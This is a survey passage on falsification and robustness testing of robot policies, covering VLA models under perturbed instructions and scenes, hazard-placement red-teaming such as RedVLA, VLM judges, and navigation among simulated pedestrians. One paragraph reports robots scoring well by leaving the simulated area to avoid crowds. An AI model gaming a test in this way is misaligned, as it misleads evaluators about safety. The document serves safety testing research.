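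Liu and colleagues warn that their benchmark "should not be treated as a real-world safety evaluation". They say this is mainly because simulated people are less varied and ambiguous than real ones, and because the simulator approximates contact from the position of the hands instead of computing realistic forces. A high safety score is therefore no evidence that a robot would stay within the force limits for a trapped hand.

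### Why these are benchmarks and not falsification

In all three benchmarks, the designers decide how the simulated person behaves before they know how the policy will respond. Liu and colleagues generate the intruder's movements independently of the policy and use the same ones for every model, so that the comparison is fair. A falsification search instead has to adapt the scenario to the policy it is testing, because a hand timed to meet one policy's gripper will arrive too early or too late for another's.

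HARP-Bench partly adapts its interruptions to the robot by triggering them when the gripper approaches. But the trigger rule is fixed, and a near miss in one episode does not affect the next. Its collision rates estimate how often a policy hits a simulated person who follows the designers' scripts, so they would change if the scripts changed.

### What a search over timing and motion would add

A tester could turn HARP-Bench into a falsification test by letting a search program choose what the benchmark now scripts or draws at random. The program could vary the delay before the avatar moves and the avatar's speed, position, motion clip and hand target. The benchmark already computes the distance between arm and avatar, which the search could use as a score that falls smoothly as they get closer. To test the separation property, the tester would subtract the protective separation distance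 from this score and count only moments when the arm is moving.

The computing time looks manageable. On one graphics processor, HARP-Bench renders about 90 frames per second with a moving avatar. A 15-second rollout has 300 frames, so rendering 1,500 rollouts would take about 84 minutes, plus the time the policy needs to compute its actions.

π0 hits the avatar in one episode out of five without any search, so a search would be more useful where the benchmark finds few collisions. In the co-presence bowl task, for example, π0 succeeds in 93 per cent of episodes and so can have hit the avatar in at most 7 per cent. The search could move the avatar's work closer to the bowls, or delay a reach until the gripper is passing. If a shift of a few centimetres or half a second produced collisions, the success rate would depend more on where the avatar happened to stand than on the policy's behaviour.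 The informed planner, which never collided, would be another good controller to test. Huck likewise found that guided search had its largest advantage over random search in well-protected cells.

Such a search would still miss some hazards, because the avatar in the recorded clips doesn't flinch when the arm swings towards it. The simulator also uses the avatar's body only to calculate distances, so it cannot show how hard the arm hit it. The tester would have to check the arm's speed before contact instead.

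### Vision-language models as judges

HARP-Bench can compute distances because the simulator tracks the position of everything in the scene. A video of a real robot doesn't include this data, so a tester might ask a vision-language model whether the robot touched anyone. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tests this idea with TouchSafeBench, a benchmark of 2,940 simulated episodes in which a mobile robot shares a home with a walking person. The benchmark evaluates the vision-language models, not the robot's controller.

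Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 on clips that each show three moments from an episode. In one task, the model must decide whether the robot is safe, touching the surroundings or touching the person. In the other, it must warn of an imminent collision. The correct answers come from the simulator's contact record. The tests used various combinations of camera views and depth images.

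On average, the models recognised 39 per cent of collisions with the person and 21 per cent of collisions with the surroundings. The best macro-F1 score for recognising the current state was 56 out of 100, compared with 74 for a human expert who saw the same camera views. Macro-F1 penalises both missed and false detections and weights the three answers equally. On the warning task, GPT-5.5 raised a false alarm for 74 per cent of near misses, compared with 22 per cent for the expert.

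Both kinds of error would be especially harmful in a search. A judge that misses three in five collisions would make the program discard most of its counterexamples. False alarms would also mislead the search, because the optimiser seeks high-scoring scenes and would collect ones that the judge wrongly labels as dangerous. The tester can avoid both problems by reading contacts directly from the simulator.

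The weakness also appears with real images. On recordings of a robot among walking people, GPT-5.5 distinguished safe distances from near-collisions correctly 52 per cent of the time, about as good as guessing. Its distance estimates correlated only weakly with motion-capture measurements (r = 0.24). Newer models may do better, but a tester should measure a model's error rate on clips with known contacts before relying on it as a judge.

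### No published search combines VLA models and people

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to run a falsification search on a VLA model with people in the scene. One of the closest studies, *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), searches for scenes that make VLA models fail by varying 25 parameters such as object positions, lighting and camera angle. But its scenes contain no people, and it defines failure as an unfinished task rather than a broken safety limit. The search also gives no credit for scenes in which the model fails every time, because the researchers want successful runs for retraining, whereas a safety tester would want to keep those scenes.

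*FATE-VLA* (2026) also steers its tests towards scenes where it predicts failure, but it tests task scenes rather than human behaviour. *RedVLA* (2026) provokes physical hazards, though none of its four hazard categories is injury to a person. The "collaborative" category in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, a benchmark by Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), measures the gap between the robot's own two arms. *GenPHRI* (2026) includes simulated human bodies in its 50 caregiving scenarios, but it too is a benchmark, as are *SafeManip* and the force tests by Fan and colleagues.

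| Work | Controller | Simulated person | How the next scenario is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huck and colleagues | Conventional | Worker | Search guided by risk |
| Zhou and colleagues | Learned, including VLA models | Avatar with recorded motions | Scripts with random variation |
| Cui and colleagues | VLA models | Human stand-in or hand | Preset starting states |
| Liu and colleagues | Learned, including VLA models | Avatar with generated motions | Fixed set of test episodes |
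| Zhao and colleagues | VLA models | None | Search guided by task failure |

The missing experiment could use an existing simulator. Zhou and colleagues have published their code, and the search methods used by Huck and colleagues could work with a VLA model because they treat the controller as a black box. The main extra work would be repeated runs for policies that sample their actions at random.

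## How do perturbed instructions and scenes make robot policies fail?

Researchers have tested VLA models far more often without people in the scene than with them. In most of these studies, they change one part of a task and see whether the robot still copes. Such a change is a perturbation, and the main kinds are easy to picture in the bin-picking cell:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Grab the brackets" instead of "pick up the brackets", or a request for something else |
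| Objects and layout | A spanner left in the bin, or a bracket ten centimetres further left |
| Camera and lighting | A knocked camera, or sunlight on the steel |
| Physical properties | A larger or heavier bracket |
| Added hazards | A knife lying where the gripper will close |

Nearly all these studies record only whether the robot completed its task, so, like LIBERO's own check, they can count a run as a success even if the arm hurt somebody. They also count a run as a failure if the arm freezes harmlessly above the bin. Task failures still matter for safety because they show what a policy responds to. An arm that keeps reaching for the place where a bracket used to be may also reach there when a hand is in that place.

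### Changing the instruction

The LIBERO benchmark tests policies on the same tasks they trained on, with the objects moved by amounts too small to notice. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *LIBERO-PRO*, a fixed benchmark with larger changes, and tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on it. Success rates above 90 per cent on LIBERO fell to zero in some of the new settings.

Their demonstrations suggest why. The policy seemed to recognise the scene and replay the movement that went with it. In one task, the robot has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm moved almost the same way as before. When they swapped the bottle for a tin of alphabet soup, it picked up the soup, and when they removed the bottle, it closed its gripper on empty air.

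Paraphrases alone cannot reveal this behaviour, because a policy that ignores its instruction will do equally well under any wording. In *CounterAlign*, Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on the same benchmark. The table shows their success rates, in per cent, averaged over LIBERO's four task groups.

| Model | Paraphrased instruction | Changed object appearance | Moved object | Changed task |
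|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 59 | 47 | 6 | 1 |
| VLA-Adapter | 91 | 74 | 0 | 20 |
| xVLA | 83 | 79 | 6 | 17 |
| π0.5 | 95 | 86 | 27 | 25 |
| CounterAlign | 97 | 81 | 41 | 41 |

Kondoh and colleagues trained the model CounterAlign partly on recorded movements paired with the wrong instructions, to teach it which movements do not fit a request. This training helped, but the model still failed most of the changed tasks.

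A changed task in *LIBERO-PRO* can also bring in new objects, so these failures are not all about language. Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, isolated the instruction by keeping each starting scene identical and asking for something else that the arm could physically do there. They ran π0.5 on 40 original LIBERO tasks and 59 new ones, 20 times each. Its success rate was 93.8 per cent on the original tasks and 21.4 per cent on the new ones:

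| What the new instruction changed | Tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The object to pick up | 38 | 29.3% |
| Which of several similar objects to pick up, described by its position | 5 | 11.0% |
| The action, such as opening a drawer | 3 | 31.7% |
| Where to put the object | 13 | 0% |

In 260 runs with a new destination, such as the stove instead of the plate, the arm never delivered the object there. Success with a new object ranged from 0 to 80 per cent across tasks, and Hou and Zhao think the model did well when the new request resembled one from its training. Further training on a single new task raised success on it from 3.75 to 90 per cent, but training on five at once brought success to only 28 per cent.

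At least one VLA model, π0.5, reacts strongly to changes in its instructions. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a fixed benchmark with 28 tasks and 19 perturbations, tested four such changes on π0.5 and on ACT, a smaller policy without large-scale pre-training. On two-arm tasks, π0.5 succeeded only 12.6 per cent of the time without any perturbation. Relative to that rate, its success fell by 64 per cent with a paraphrase, 72 per cent with no instruction, 88 per cent with an instruction for another task and 91 per cent with random English words. ACT performed almost equally well with every instruction, so it probably ignored them.

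A robot given random words as its instruction should not carry out the task it would otherwise have done, so ACT's steady success rate is more worrying than π0.5's decline. The large drop after a harmless paraphrase, however, is a weakness.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered the instructions that accompanied 10,000 recorded moments from LIBERO and measured how the movements predicted by π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 changed. Rephrasing the instruction or naming an object that was not in the scene had little effect. Removing the instruction or reversing a direction, such as from left to right, had a strong effect. The experiment shows that words influence the predicted movements, but not that the models interpret the words correctly.

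### "Stop" and "not that one"

Suppose the integrator of the bin-picking cell passes the worker's speech to the VLA model as a new instruction. If the worker says "not that one", the scene stays the same but the arm has to choose a different object. The closest test is Hou and Zhao's change of object, where π0.5 succeeded less than a third of the time. If a worker relied on such a correction to keep the gripper away from the bracket they were holding, the arm would often reach for the bracket anyway.

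"Stop" may be even harder for a policy to follow. Kondoh and colleagues point out that a policy trained by imitation is shown what the expert did, but not which movements would have been wrong. Demonstrations of finished tasks contain few examples of an arm halting halfway because somebody asked it to. A policy that ignores the word will continue the task, and one that is sensitive to unfamiliar wording may do something else instead of stopping.

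All these studies set the instruction before the run begins, but a worker would say "stop" during the run. A falsification test could check that whenever "stop" arrives, the arm's speed falls below ε within half a second and stays there until a new instruction comes. The search would vary the command's timing and wording, and what the gripper is holding when it arrives. Even if the policy passes, the stop command still needs to go through a safety function that halts the arm whatever the model outputs, as an emergency-stop button does.

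*Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and Abhangi, 2024) uses language models to help find instructions that expose flaws in robot policies. This search is closer to falsification than testing a fixed list of paraphrases. But if the new wording asks for something slightly different, the robot may be right to behave differently, so somebody has to check that each instruction still describes the task that the success check measures.

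### Comparing one run with another

Writing a separate success check for every instruction is laborious, and such checks usually ignore how the robot moved. Metamorphic testing avoids both problems by comparing two runs whose relationship the tester can predict. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, defined five such relations:

- If a synonym replaces the verb, the gripper's path should stay the same.
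- If an extra object appears away from the target, the path should stay the same.
- If the light becomes slightly brighter or darker, the path should stay the same.
- If "pick the apple" becomes "don't pick the apple", the path should change.
- If the target moves, the path should change by a similar distance.

They measured the difference between two paths with the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, and neither turns back, this distance is the length of the shortest leash that could connect them the whole way.

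Valle and colleagues took 1,864 simulated runs in which one of five VLA models had succeeded and applied each relation to every run, which gave 9,320 pairs. With a tolerance of 0.2 m, 4,510 pairs broke their relation, and in 1,991 of these the ordinary success check detected no failure. These totals depend heavily on the tolerance. At 0.1 m, 77 per cent of pairs broke their relation, compared with 25 per cent at 0.3 m. They set the three tolerances at roughly the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances they had observed, so many violations were almost guaranteed.

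Two experts watched videos of a sample of 192 failures. Some of these runs had passed the success check and were caught only by the relations. Their faults included collisions, oscillating movements and needlessly long paths. Of the five changes, adding an irrelevant object disturbed the robots most often.

The relations therefore help pick out runs that deserve a closer look, but breaking one does not necessarily mean breaking a safety limit. The negation relation is a poor test of whether a robot will refrain from something, because any sufficiently different path satisfies it, including one that swings towards the worker.

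### Changing the scene

*VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), first released in 2024, is one of the earliest frameworks built specifically for testing VLA models. It generates scenes with ten operators, each of which changes one setting. Three operators set the type, position and orientation of the target object. Four set the number, type, position and orientation of irrelevant objects. The other three set the light's intensity and the camera's position and orientation. The program chooses the values at random, without using earlier results to guide the search, and rejects impossible tasks, such as putting an apple inside a drinks can.

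The researchers generated 18,604 scenes for four tasks and tested seven models. The best model picked up the right object in only 34.4 per cent of scenes. In one example, RT-1-X picked up a Pepsi can when it stood alone, but took the 7 Up can when two other drinks were on the table. Across the models, adding four irrelevant objects roughly halved the success rate for picking up, from 17.3 to 8.3 per cent.

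To test lighting and camera position, the researchers repeated the 1,434 runs in which a model had succeeded, with one change. Only 61.3 per cent still succeeded when the light was up to 20 times brighter or dimmer, and 34.0 per cent when the camera had moved slightly. Because the researchers repeated only successful runs, they could not detect cases where a change would have turned a failure into a success.

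Newer models do much better on perturbed tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) is a fixed benchmark with 10,030 variants of LIBERO tasks, covering camera angle, the robot's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background, image noise and layout. OpenVLA completed 15.6 per cent of the variants and its successor OpenVLA-OFT 69.6 per cent. In *RoboSeed* (2026), ABot-M0 reached 80.0 per cent without training on any of the variants. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a world action model, a newer type of policy, that reached 87.8 per cent on the variants and 98.2 per cent on the original tasks. When the arm started from an unfamiliar pose, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 31.9 per cent of runs and the world action model in 96.2 per cent.

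Larger changes of position remain difficult, as the table above shows. In the *LIBERO-PRO* experiments, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4. The arm often reached for where the object had been during training. This could become a safety problem when a robot and a worker share a bin. A worker who has just taken a bracket may still have a hand where the bracket lay, and an arm that doesn't check whether the bracket is there will reach into the same spot. None of these studies tested this situation.

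Physical properties have received less attention. Morgan and colleagues varied the size of objects, which had little effect or even helped, since a bigger banana is easier to scoop up. Their 19 perturbations do not include weight or friction. Weight could be the most important property to vary when testing a force limit, because a heavier bracket lengthens the arm's stopping distance and makes an impact harder, while the camera image may look the same.

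Morgan and colleagues also repeated part of their benchmark on a real arm, testing ACT on five tasks under seven conditions with 20 trials each. Simulated success rates predicted the real ones only moderately well (R² = 0.49). The relative effect of each perturbation transferred better, differing by an average of 12.3 percentage points between simulation and reality. These figures measure task success, so they don't show whether simulated safety violations also transfer.

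### Learning where the failures are

Randomly chosen scenes waste many runs if failures are concentrated in a few places. *FATE-VLA* uses the results of earlier runs to decide which scene to try next. Each scene consists of one of seven objects at some position and orientation on a table, and the robot has to pick it up. The simpler of its two algorithms works as follows:

1. Generate a batch of random candidate scenes.
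2. Until the model has both succeeded and failed at least once, run the candidate that differs most from every scene so far.
3. Train a classifier on the completed runs to predict whether a scene will end in failure.
4. Generate new candidates and sort them, starting with the one least like the earlier scenes. Run the first that the classifier expects to fail, or the first in the list if it expects none to.
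5. Add the result to the training data, retrain the classifier and return to step 4.

The other algorithm gives each candidate a score, α·p + (1 − α)·d, where p is the predicted probability of failure and d is the distance from earlier scenes, scaled from 0 to 1. The weight α is the share of the test budget already spent, up to a maximum of 0.85. Suppose scene A has p = 0.8 and d = 0.2, while scene B has p = 0.4 and d = 0.9. Halfway through the budget, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.65, so the algorithm picks B, which is farther from earlier scenes. Near the end, with α at 0.85, A scores 0.71 and B scores 0.48, so it picks A, which is more likely to cause a failure.

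The researchers ran each method ten times with 200 scenes per run. The table shows the share of scenes in which the model failed.

| Model | Random scenes | Diverse scenes, no predictor | Best version with a predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

GR00T-N1.6's success rate fell from 64.4 to 34.7 per cent when only the choice of scenes changed. The lower figure therefore measures how well the search worked and does not estimate how the robot would perform in use. Choosing diverse scenes without a predictor was hardly better than choosing at random, so nearly all of the search's improvement came from the predictor.

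The predictor can help only if failures follow a pattern. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *VoxelSBFL*, found some evidence that they do. They divided the robot's workspace into small cubes and used 96,000 simulated runs by four models to map which cubes the gripper tended to pass through in failed runs. When they used the map to score one failed and one successful run, neither of which had been used to build it, the failed run scored higher about 70 per cent of the time. The map worked less well on a different task. It also cannot show that passing through a cube causes failure, since the gripper may be there because the run has already gone wrong.

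*FATE-VLA* tested a single task in simulation and counts missed grasps, rather than broken safety limits, as failures. A tester could replace its pass-or-fail label with the result of a safety check, but the predictor cannot start learning until the first failure. Finding one takes only a few runs when a third of scenes fail. If a policy broke the separation limit in one scene out of 10,000, the program would use all its runs on scenes picked for diversity, a method that was barely better than chance. The predictor could learn from a robustness score before the first violation.

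### Placing a hazard in the robot's path

Unlike the benchmarks and searches above, *RedVLA* looks for violations of stated safety rules. It adds one hazardous object to an ordinary LIBERO scene and leaves the instruction unchanged.

In the first stage, the program analyzes how the arm moves when nothing is wrong. It identifies the corridor the gripper travels through, the places where it grasps things and any place where it moves back and forth. It then puts the hazard in one of these regions, such as an obstacle in the corridor or a knife where the gripper will close. A trial with a stand-in VLA model checks that the violation can happen and that the task is still possible.

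In the second stage, the program runs the model under test. If there is no violation, it finds the point where the gripper came closest to the hazard or, for grasping hazards, the nearest point at which the gripper closed. It moves the hazard up to a centimetre towards that point and runs the model again. If the new position is physically impossible, such as inside another object, it halves the step. The search stops at the first violation or after ten rounds.

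| Model | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.9% |
| VLA-Adapter | 89.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.5% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 91.6% |
| π0 | 93.2% |
| π0.5 | 95.5% |

These rates are for up to ten rounds of adjustment. When the researchers reran the finished scenes on the same models, 46 to 71 per cent of runs caused a violation. The rerun rate is a better measure of how dangerous a scene is.

In all three model families, the more capable version violated the rules more often. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 76.5 per cent for OpenVLA, but its violation rate was 25.6 percentage points higher. In the other two families, the difference was only about two points. Almost all of OpenVLA's apparent advantage over π0.5 came from violations that require two events in a certain order, such as picking up something sharp and then carrying it over something fragile.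 OpenVLA committed these in 23 to 28 per cent of cases and π0.5 in 90 to 98 per cent. The two models were about equally bad on violations that happen in a single moment. OpenVLA often failed before it reached the second event, so its lower violation rate doesn't show that it was safer. *MANIGUARD* showed the same effect with π0.

The developers also tested π0 and π0.5 on real Franka arms, using three tasks such as putting a carrot on a bowl. Without hazards, the arms succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. When there was a knife on the target object or cups along the path, they grabbed the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80 per cent of trials. These rates are imprecise because each task had only ten trials; eight violations in ten would be compatible with a true rate between about 49 and 94 per cent. The trials show that this kind of failure also happens on real robots.

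*RedVLA* moves objects but not people. A person's hand enters the bin, moves around and leaves, so the search would have to adjust the hand's timing as well as its position.

### Are such scenes contrived?

*RedVLA* requires that the task remain feasible. The search may not, for example, wall off the target so that the arm has to knock something over to reach it. If a safe way to finish the task exists and the policy doesn't take it, the fault lies at least partly with the policy. The requirement therefore partly answers the objection that any robot will hit something if a program keeps moving an obstacle into its path.

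However, the check is weaker than the requirement, because the program tests feasibility only when it first places the hazard. It then assumes that a safe solution will remain if it moves the hazard a little. In one group of scenes, all six models reached for the hazard instead of the object they were supposed to pick up, so none ever completed the task. A safe solution may well have existed, but the models' runs cannot prove it. A more convincing check would be to give each finished scene to a conventional planner that knows where everything is, like the informed planner in HARP-Bench. If the planner completed the task without breaking the rule, the scene would be a fair test.

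Two other results count against the objection. The first stage caused violations in 39 to 57 per cent of single runs before any fine adjustment, so the hazards did not have to be in exactly the right place. Scenes adjusted for one model also caused violations in other models, in 38 to 69 per cent of single runs, so the search had found some weaknesses that the models share.

A feasible scene may still be unlikely. People rarely leave a knife on top of a carrot, so a violation rate from such scenes cannot predict how many accidents will happen in a kitchen or a factory. This objection would be weaker for the bin-picking cell, where the worker and the robot reach for the same brackets and a hand in the gripper's path is part of the job.

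## How are navigation policies tested among pedestrians?

Suppose a mobile robot brings brackets to the bin-picking cell along an aisle that people also use. The worker at the bin stays in one place, but the robot may meet several people at once in the aisle, and each may walk on, step aside or stop to look. The robot can hit someone or crush them against a shelf. It can also cause harm by standing still, for example by blocking an emergency exit.

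More people and more space give the tester more to vary. If each of ten people has a starting point, a destination and a walking speed, a scenario already has 50 variables. Testers therefore usually leave the details of each person's path to a pedestrian model.

### Pedestrian models

The social force model, which Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár published in 1995, treats a pedestrian as a particle. In a simple version, the pedestrian's acceleration is

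a = (v₀ − v)/T + Σ A·e^(−d/B)

The first term pulls the person's velocity v towards their preferred velocity v₀ over a time T of about half a second. The second adds a push away from every other person and obstacle. A sets the strength of the push, and B sets how quickly it fades with the distance d. The simulated person makes way for the robot only if the tester includes it in the sum.

Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA) is a geometric method. Each walker picks the velocity closest to its preferred one that avoids a collision over the next few seconds, assuming the other party does half the avoiding. Robots can also use ORCA as a planner.

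Some tests replay recorded trajectories, which preserve the speeds and crossings of real people. In *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extracted pedestrians' paths from first-person videos of city walks. In their simulation, the robot can move freely, but the people follow their recorded paths and do not react to it. *GDPR-Aware Trajectory Sharing for ISAC-Assisted Robot Navigation* (2026) moves a recorded track so that it crosses the robot's route at a random moment, which creates a conflict without changing how the person walks.

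Learned models predict each person's next steps from the recent movement of the people and the robot. This lets simulated pedestrians react to the robot, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the models smooth out rare behaviour.

All these pedestrians are just trying to reach a destination. *Stranger Danger!* (2024) makes them harder to predict by adding random noise to ORCA, though it acknowledges that real people do not move that way. *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (2023) includes aggressive and distracted people. An adversarial pedestrian, like the simulated workers in robot cells, instead looks for ways to make the robot fail.

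### Pedestrians who always yield

A pedestrian who always gets out of the way can make a dangerous robot look safe. In *Learning When to Adapt*, Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a fixed benchmark with 20 ORCA pedestrians in a 12 × 12 m area. They ran each controller 1,250 times with each type of crowd. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

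| Controller | All yield | Half yield | None yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classical planners** | | | |
| ORCA | 0.7 | 11.8 | 29.2 |
| BRNE, based on game theory | 2.4 | 53.9 | 76.0 |
| **Learned policies** | | | |
| CrowdNav++ | 5.4 | 14.6 | 20.8 |
| GenSafeNav, trained with yielding people | 0.8 | 17.6 | 40.5 |
| GenSafeNav, trained with unyielding people | 0.0 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

When pedestrians yielded to the robot, one version of GenSafeNav had ten collisions and a more cautious version had none, but the less cautious version's paths were a third shorter. A tester who used only yielding pedestrians might have preferred it for that reason. When pedestrians ignored the robot, the less cautious version collided 14 times as often as the cautious one. The two classical planners had the same weakness because they expect pedestrians to help avoid a collision.

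*Crowd-Aware Robot Navigation for Pedestrians with Multiple Collision Avoidance Strategies* (2021) notes that most crowd-navigation methods assume one avoidance strategy and are tested only against pedestrians who follow it. In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026), the simulated people cannot see the robot during training, so that the policy learns to take full responsibility for avoiding them. For realism, they can see it during testing, so they may prevent some of the collisions the test is meant to find.

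Wang and colleagues trained policies with three kinds of pedestrian and tested each policy with all three. These are the percentages of runs in which the robot hit somebody:

| Pedestrians in training | Tested with recorded paths | Tested with social force | Tested with learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded paths | 4.4 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Social force | 21.1 | 7.6 | 21.8 |
| Learned model | 5.7 | 2.3 | 5.2 |

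Every policy had less than half as many collisions with social-force pedestrians as with recorded ones. The learned pedestrians could also react to the robot, but they produced almost as many collisions as the recordings, so pedestrians' ability to react does not by itself make the test easier.

Testing with recorded pedestrians can also make a robot look worse than it is. When Wang and colleagues replaced the robot's path with that of the person who had filmed the video, the simulator still reported a pedestrian collision in 21 per cent of runs. That person is unlikely to have bumped into people that often, so errors in the reconstructed positions probably account for many of these collisions.

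### Who caused the collision?

If a pedestrian runs into a robot that has already stopped, better driving by the robot would not have prevented the collision. Counting such collisions against the policy would also ruin a search for failures, because running into a stopped robot is the easiest way for an adversarial pedestrian to cause contact.

The safety rule in the mobile-robot study by Huck and colleagues excludes these collisions and those from behind, but their risk score still counts them. As written, the formula assigns at least 100 points to any collision and at most 1 to a near miss, so the simulated worker could earn a high score from a collision that the safety rule excludes. Anyone reusing the formula could correct this by setting the score for excluded collisions to zero.

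A logical property can express the same rule. Let d be the gap between the robot and a person, and let β be the angle between the robot's direction of travel and the direction to that person. Somebody straight ahead is at 0° and somebody straight behind is at 180°. For every person, the property is

G( (v_r > ε and β < 135°) ⇒ d > 0 )

This means a moving robot must never touch anyone outside a 90° sector behind it. The rule excludes both of Huck's cases but still counts contact with the robot's side. If collisions counted only when the robot was driving towards the person, the one in the gap between the scanner fields would have been excluded, because the robot was moving past the worker.

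The robot's speed and direction should be measured at the point on it nearest the person, because a long robot turning on the spot can hit somebody with a corner while its centre stays still.

One loophole remains. A robot could overtake somebody, cut in front of them and brake, and the property would blame the person who walked into it. A time window closes the loophole:

G( (v_r > ε and β < 135°) ⇒ G[0, 1 s] d > 0 )

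In this version, the robot is responsible for any contact that occurs within a second of its moving while the person was ahead of it or beside it. The length of this window is a judgement. A robot that correctly makes a protective stop half a second before a distracted person walks into it would fail, although speed and separation monitoring permits contact with a stopped robot. The version without a window is more suitable for testing only the protective stop.

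Speed limits can make blame harder to assign. Wang and colleagues ran their learned policy on a real four-legged robot, and its only failure in 20 trials came when a person walked towards it. The hardware limited the robot to 0.5 m/s, so it couldn't get out of the way in time. Under both properties, the robot would be at fault if it was touched while still trying to move aside, but not if it had stopped in good time and waited.

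A policy can satisfy either property by never moving, so blocking needs a property of its own. For example, whenever the robot obstructs somebody's only route, it must clear the route within ten seconds:

G( route blocked ⇒ F[0, 10 s] route clear )

To check for crushing, the tester can use the same test for trapped contact as in the bin. Simulators that represent people as discs on a flat floor, like those of Wang and Santjoko, can detect contact but cannot calculate how hard the robot presses.

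### Searches against classical planners

In the mobile-robot study, the worker and the robot started either on crossing paths, head-on, or with the robot behind the worker. The robot had no laser scanner, one with a range of 1.25 m, or one with a range of 2 m. For each of the nine combinations, the researchers ran each search method three times, with up to 20,000 attempts per run.

Without a scanner, every method, including random movement, found all eight possible types of collision. With a scanner, no method found more than eight of the nine possible types in any set-up. The researchers had to help the random worker by stopping it from walking into walls, which it kept doing at first.

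The experiments test only the controller's decisions, because the simulation supplies the worker's exact position and heading. In the real factory, ceiling cameras measure both. Huck and colleagues leave measurement errors and other random effects to future work.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*, used a vision-language model to generate the human behaviour. They tested a PAL Robotics warehouse robot that navigates with Nav2, a conventional navigation program. The model, GPT-4.1, receives a labelled map, the robot's route and a requirement that the test should make the robot violate. It describes a plausible activity, such as sorting packages, and turns it into a list of points for two simulated people to visit. After each simulation, it receives everyone's positions and a score, and revises the paths. After four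 revisions, it has to generate a new activity.

Wu and colleagues compared this search with the same language model without feedback or memory. Their collision counter uses positions, headings and speeds to determine who ran into whom, and the table gives the average number of collisions the robot caused.

| Route | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
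| 3, close to boxes | 0.7 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 5, straight | 3.5 | 5.3 |

Eight separate collisions on a nine-metre route seem unlikely, so the counter probably registers one encounter several times. Feedback also made the movements of the people and the robot less varied on all five routes, even though the written descriptions became more varied. Descriptions of ten different warehouse activities may therefore produce much the same encounter.

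The search score is the robot's distance to the nearest object, averaged over the whole run. This favours scenarios in which people stay close to the robot over those in which somebody collides with it once and walks away. The lowest distance in the run would be a better score. The simulated people also react to the robot according to the social force model, so the search may have missed collisions that only an inattentive person would cause.

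### Learned policies in crowds

The results above for learned policies come from fixed benchmarks, but they can still help testers decide where to search for failures. In *SNAP* (2026), a learned policy reached its goal in 82.0 per cent of runs among 10 pedestrians and 73.2 per cent among 16, but it had much more difficulty with faster pedestrians than with larger crowds. The policy's input covers only a 5 × 5 m area centred on the robot, which is 1.5 m long. Somebody walking at 1.6 m/s would get from the edge of that area to the front of the robot in about 1.1 seconds.

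Crowd size had a larger effect in *TASC* (2026), where pedestrians sometimes stop at random and vary in how strongly they react to the robot. Its policy hit a pedestrian in 4.5 per cent of runs with five people and 17.4 per cent with ten. The two studies used different robots and spaces, so their collision rates are not directly comparable.

A policy can also score well by avoiding the test. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) reports that robots in a popular simulator could bypass a dense crowd by leaving the simulated area. In a real aisle, a wall would block that route. The researchers now count crossing the boundary as a collision.

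*Structured Graph Network for Constrained Robot Crowd Navigation with Low Fidelity Simulation* (2024) describes a real-world trial of a small wheeled robot with a learned policy. The robot avoided people whether they reacted to it or ignored it, but failed when they intentionally blocked its path, a behaviour absent from the training simulation. A simulated adversarial pedestrian could have revealed the problem before the trial, provided that the tester counted both blocked robots and collisions as failures.

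### What practitioners report

In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025) describe how ANYbotics, a Swiss maker of four-legged inspection robots, came to use the search tool Surrealist routinely. Surrealist moves, resizes and rotates obstacles to bring the robot as close to them as possible. Its scenes contain no people or other moving objects, and the paper does not say whether the navigation algorithms were learned.

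In a pilot, the search generated 429 tests against one experimental algorithm. The algorithm succeeded in 40.3 per cent of them, and a safety layer halted the robot in another 42.2 per cent. A newer algorithm succeeded in 71.2 per cent of the same tests, but this comparison favours it because the search had tailored them to the older algorithm's weaknesses. The newer algorithm succeeded in 68.3 per cent of 422 tests tailored to its own weaknesses, so most of the improvement seems to be real.

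The company then used the tool for six months on five of its own algorithms, and eight engineers completed a survey. All eight rated it effective or very effective at finding unknown failures, though only three had used it hands-on. One would not release a navigation algorithm without it. Half considered it about as efficient as their existing methods, with automation as its main benefit. They also asked for moving obstacles, irregular shapes and more realistic sensor noise.

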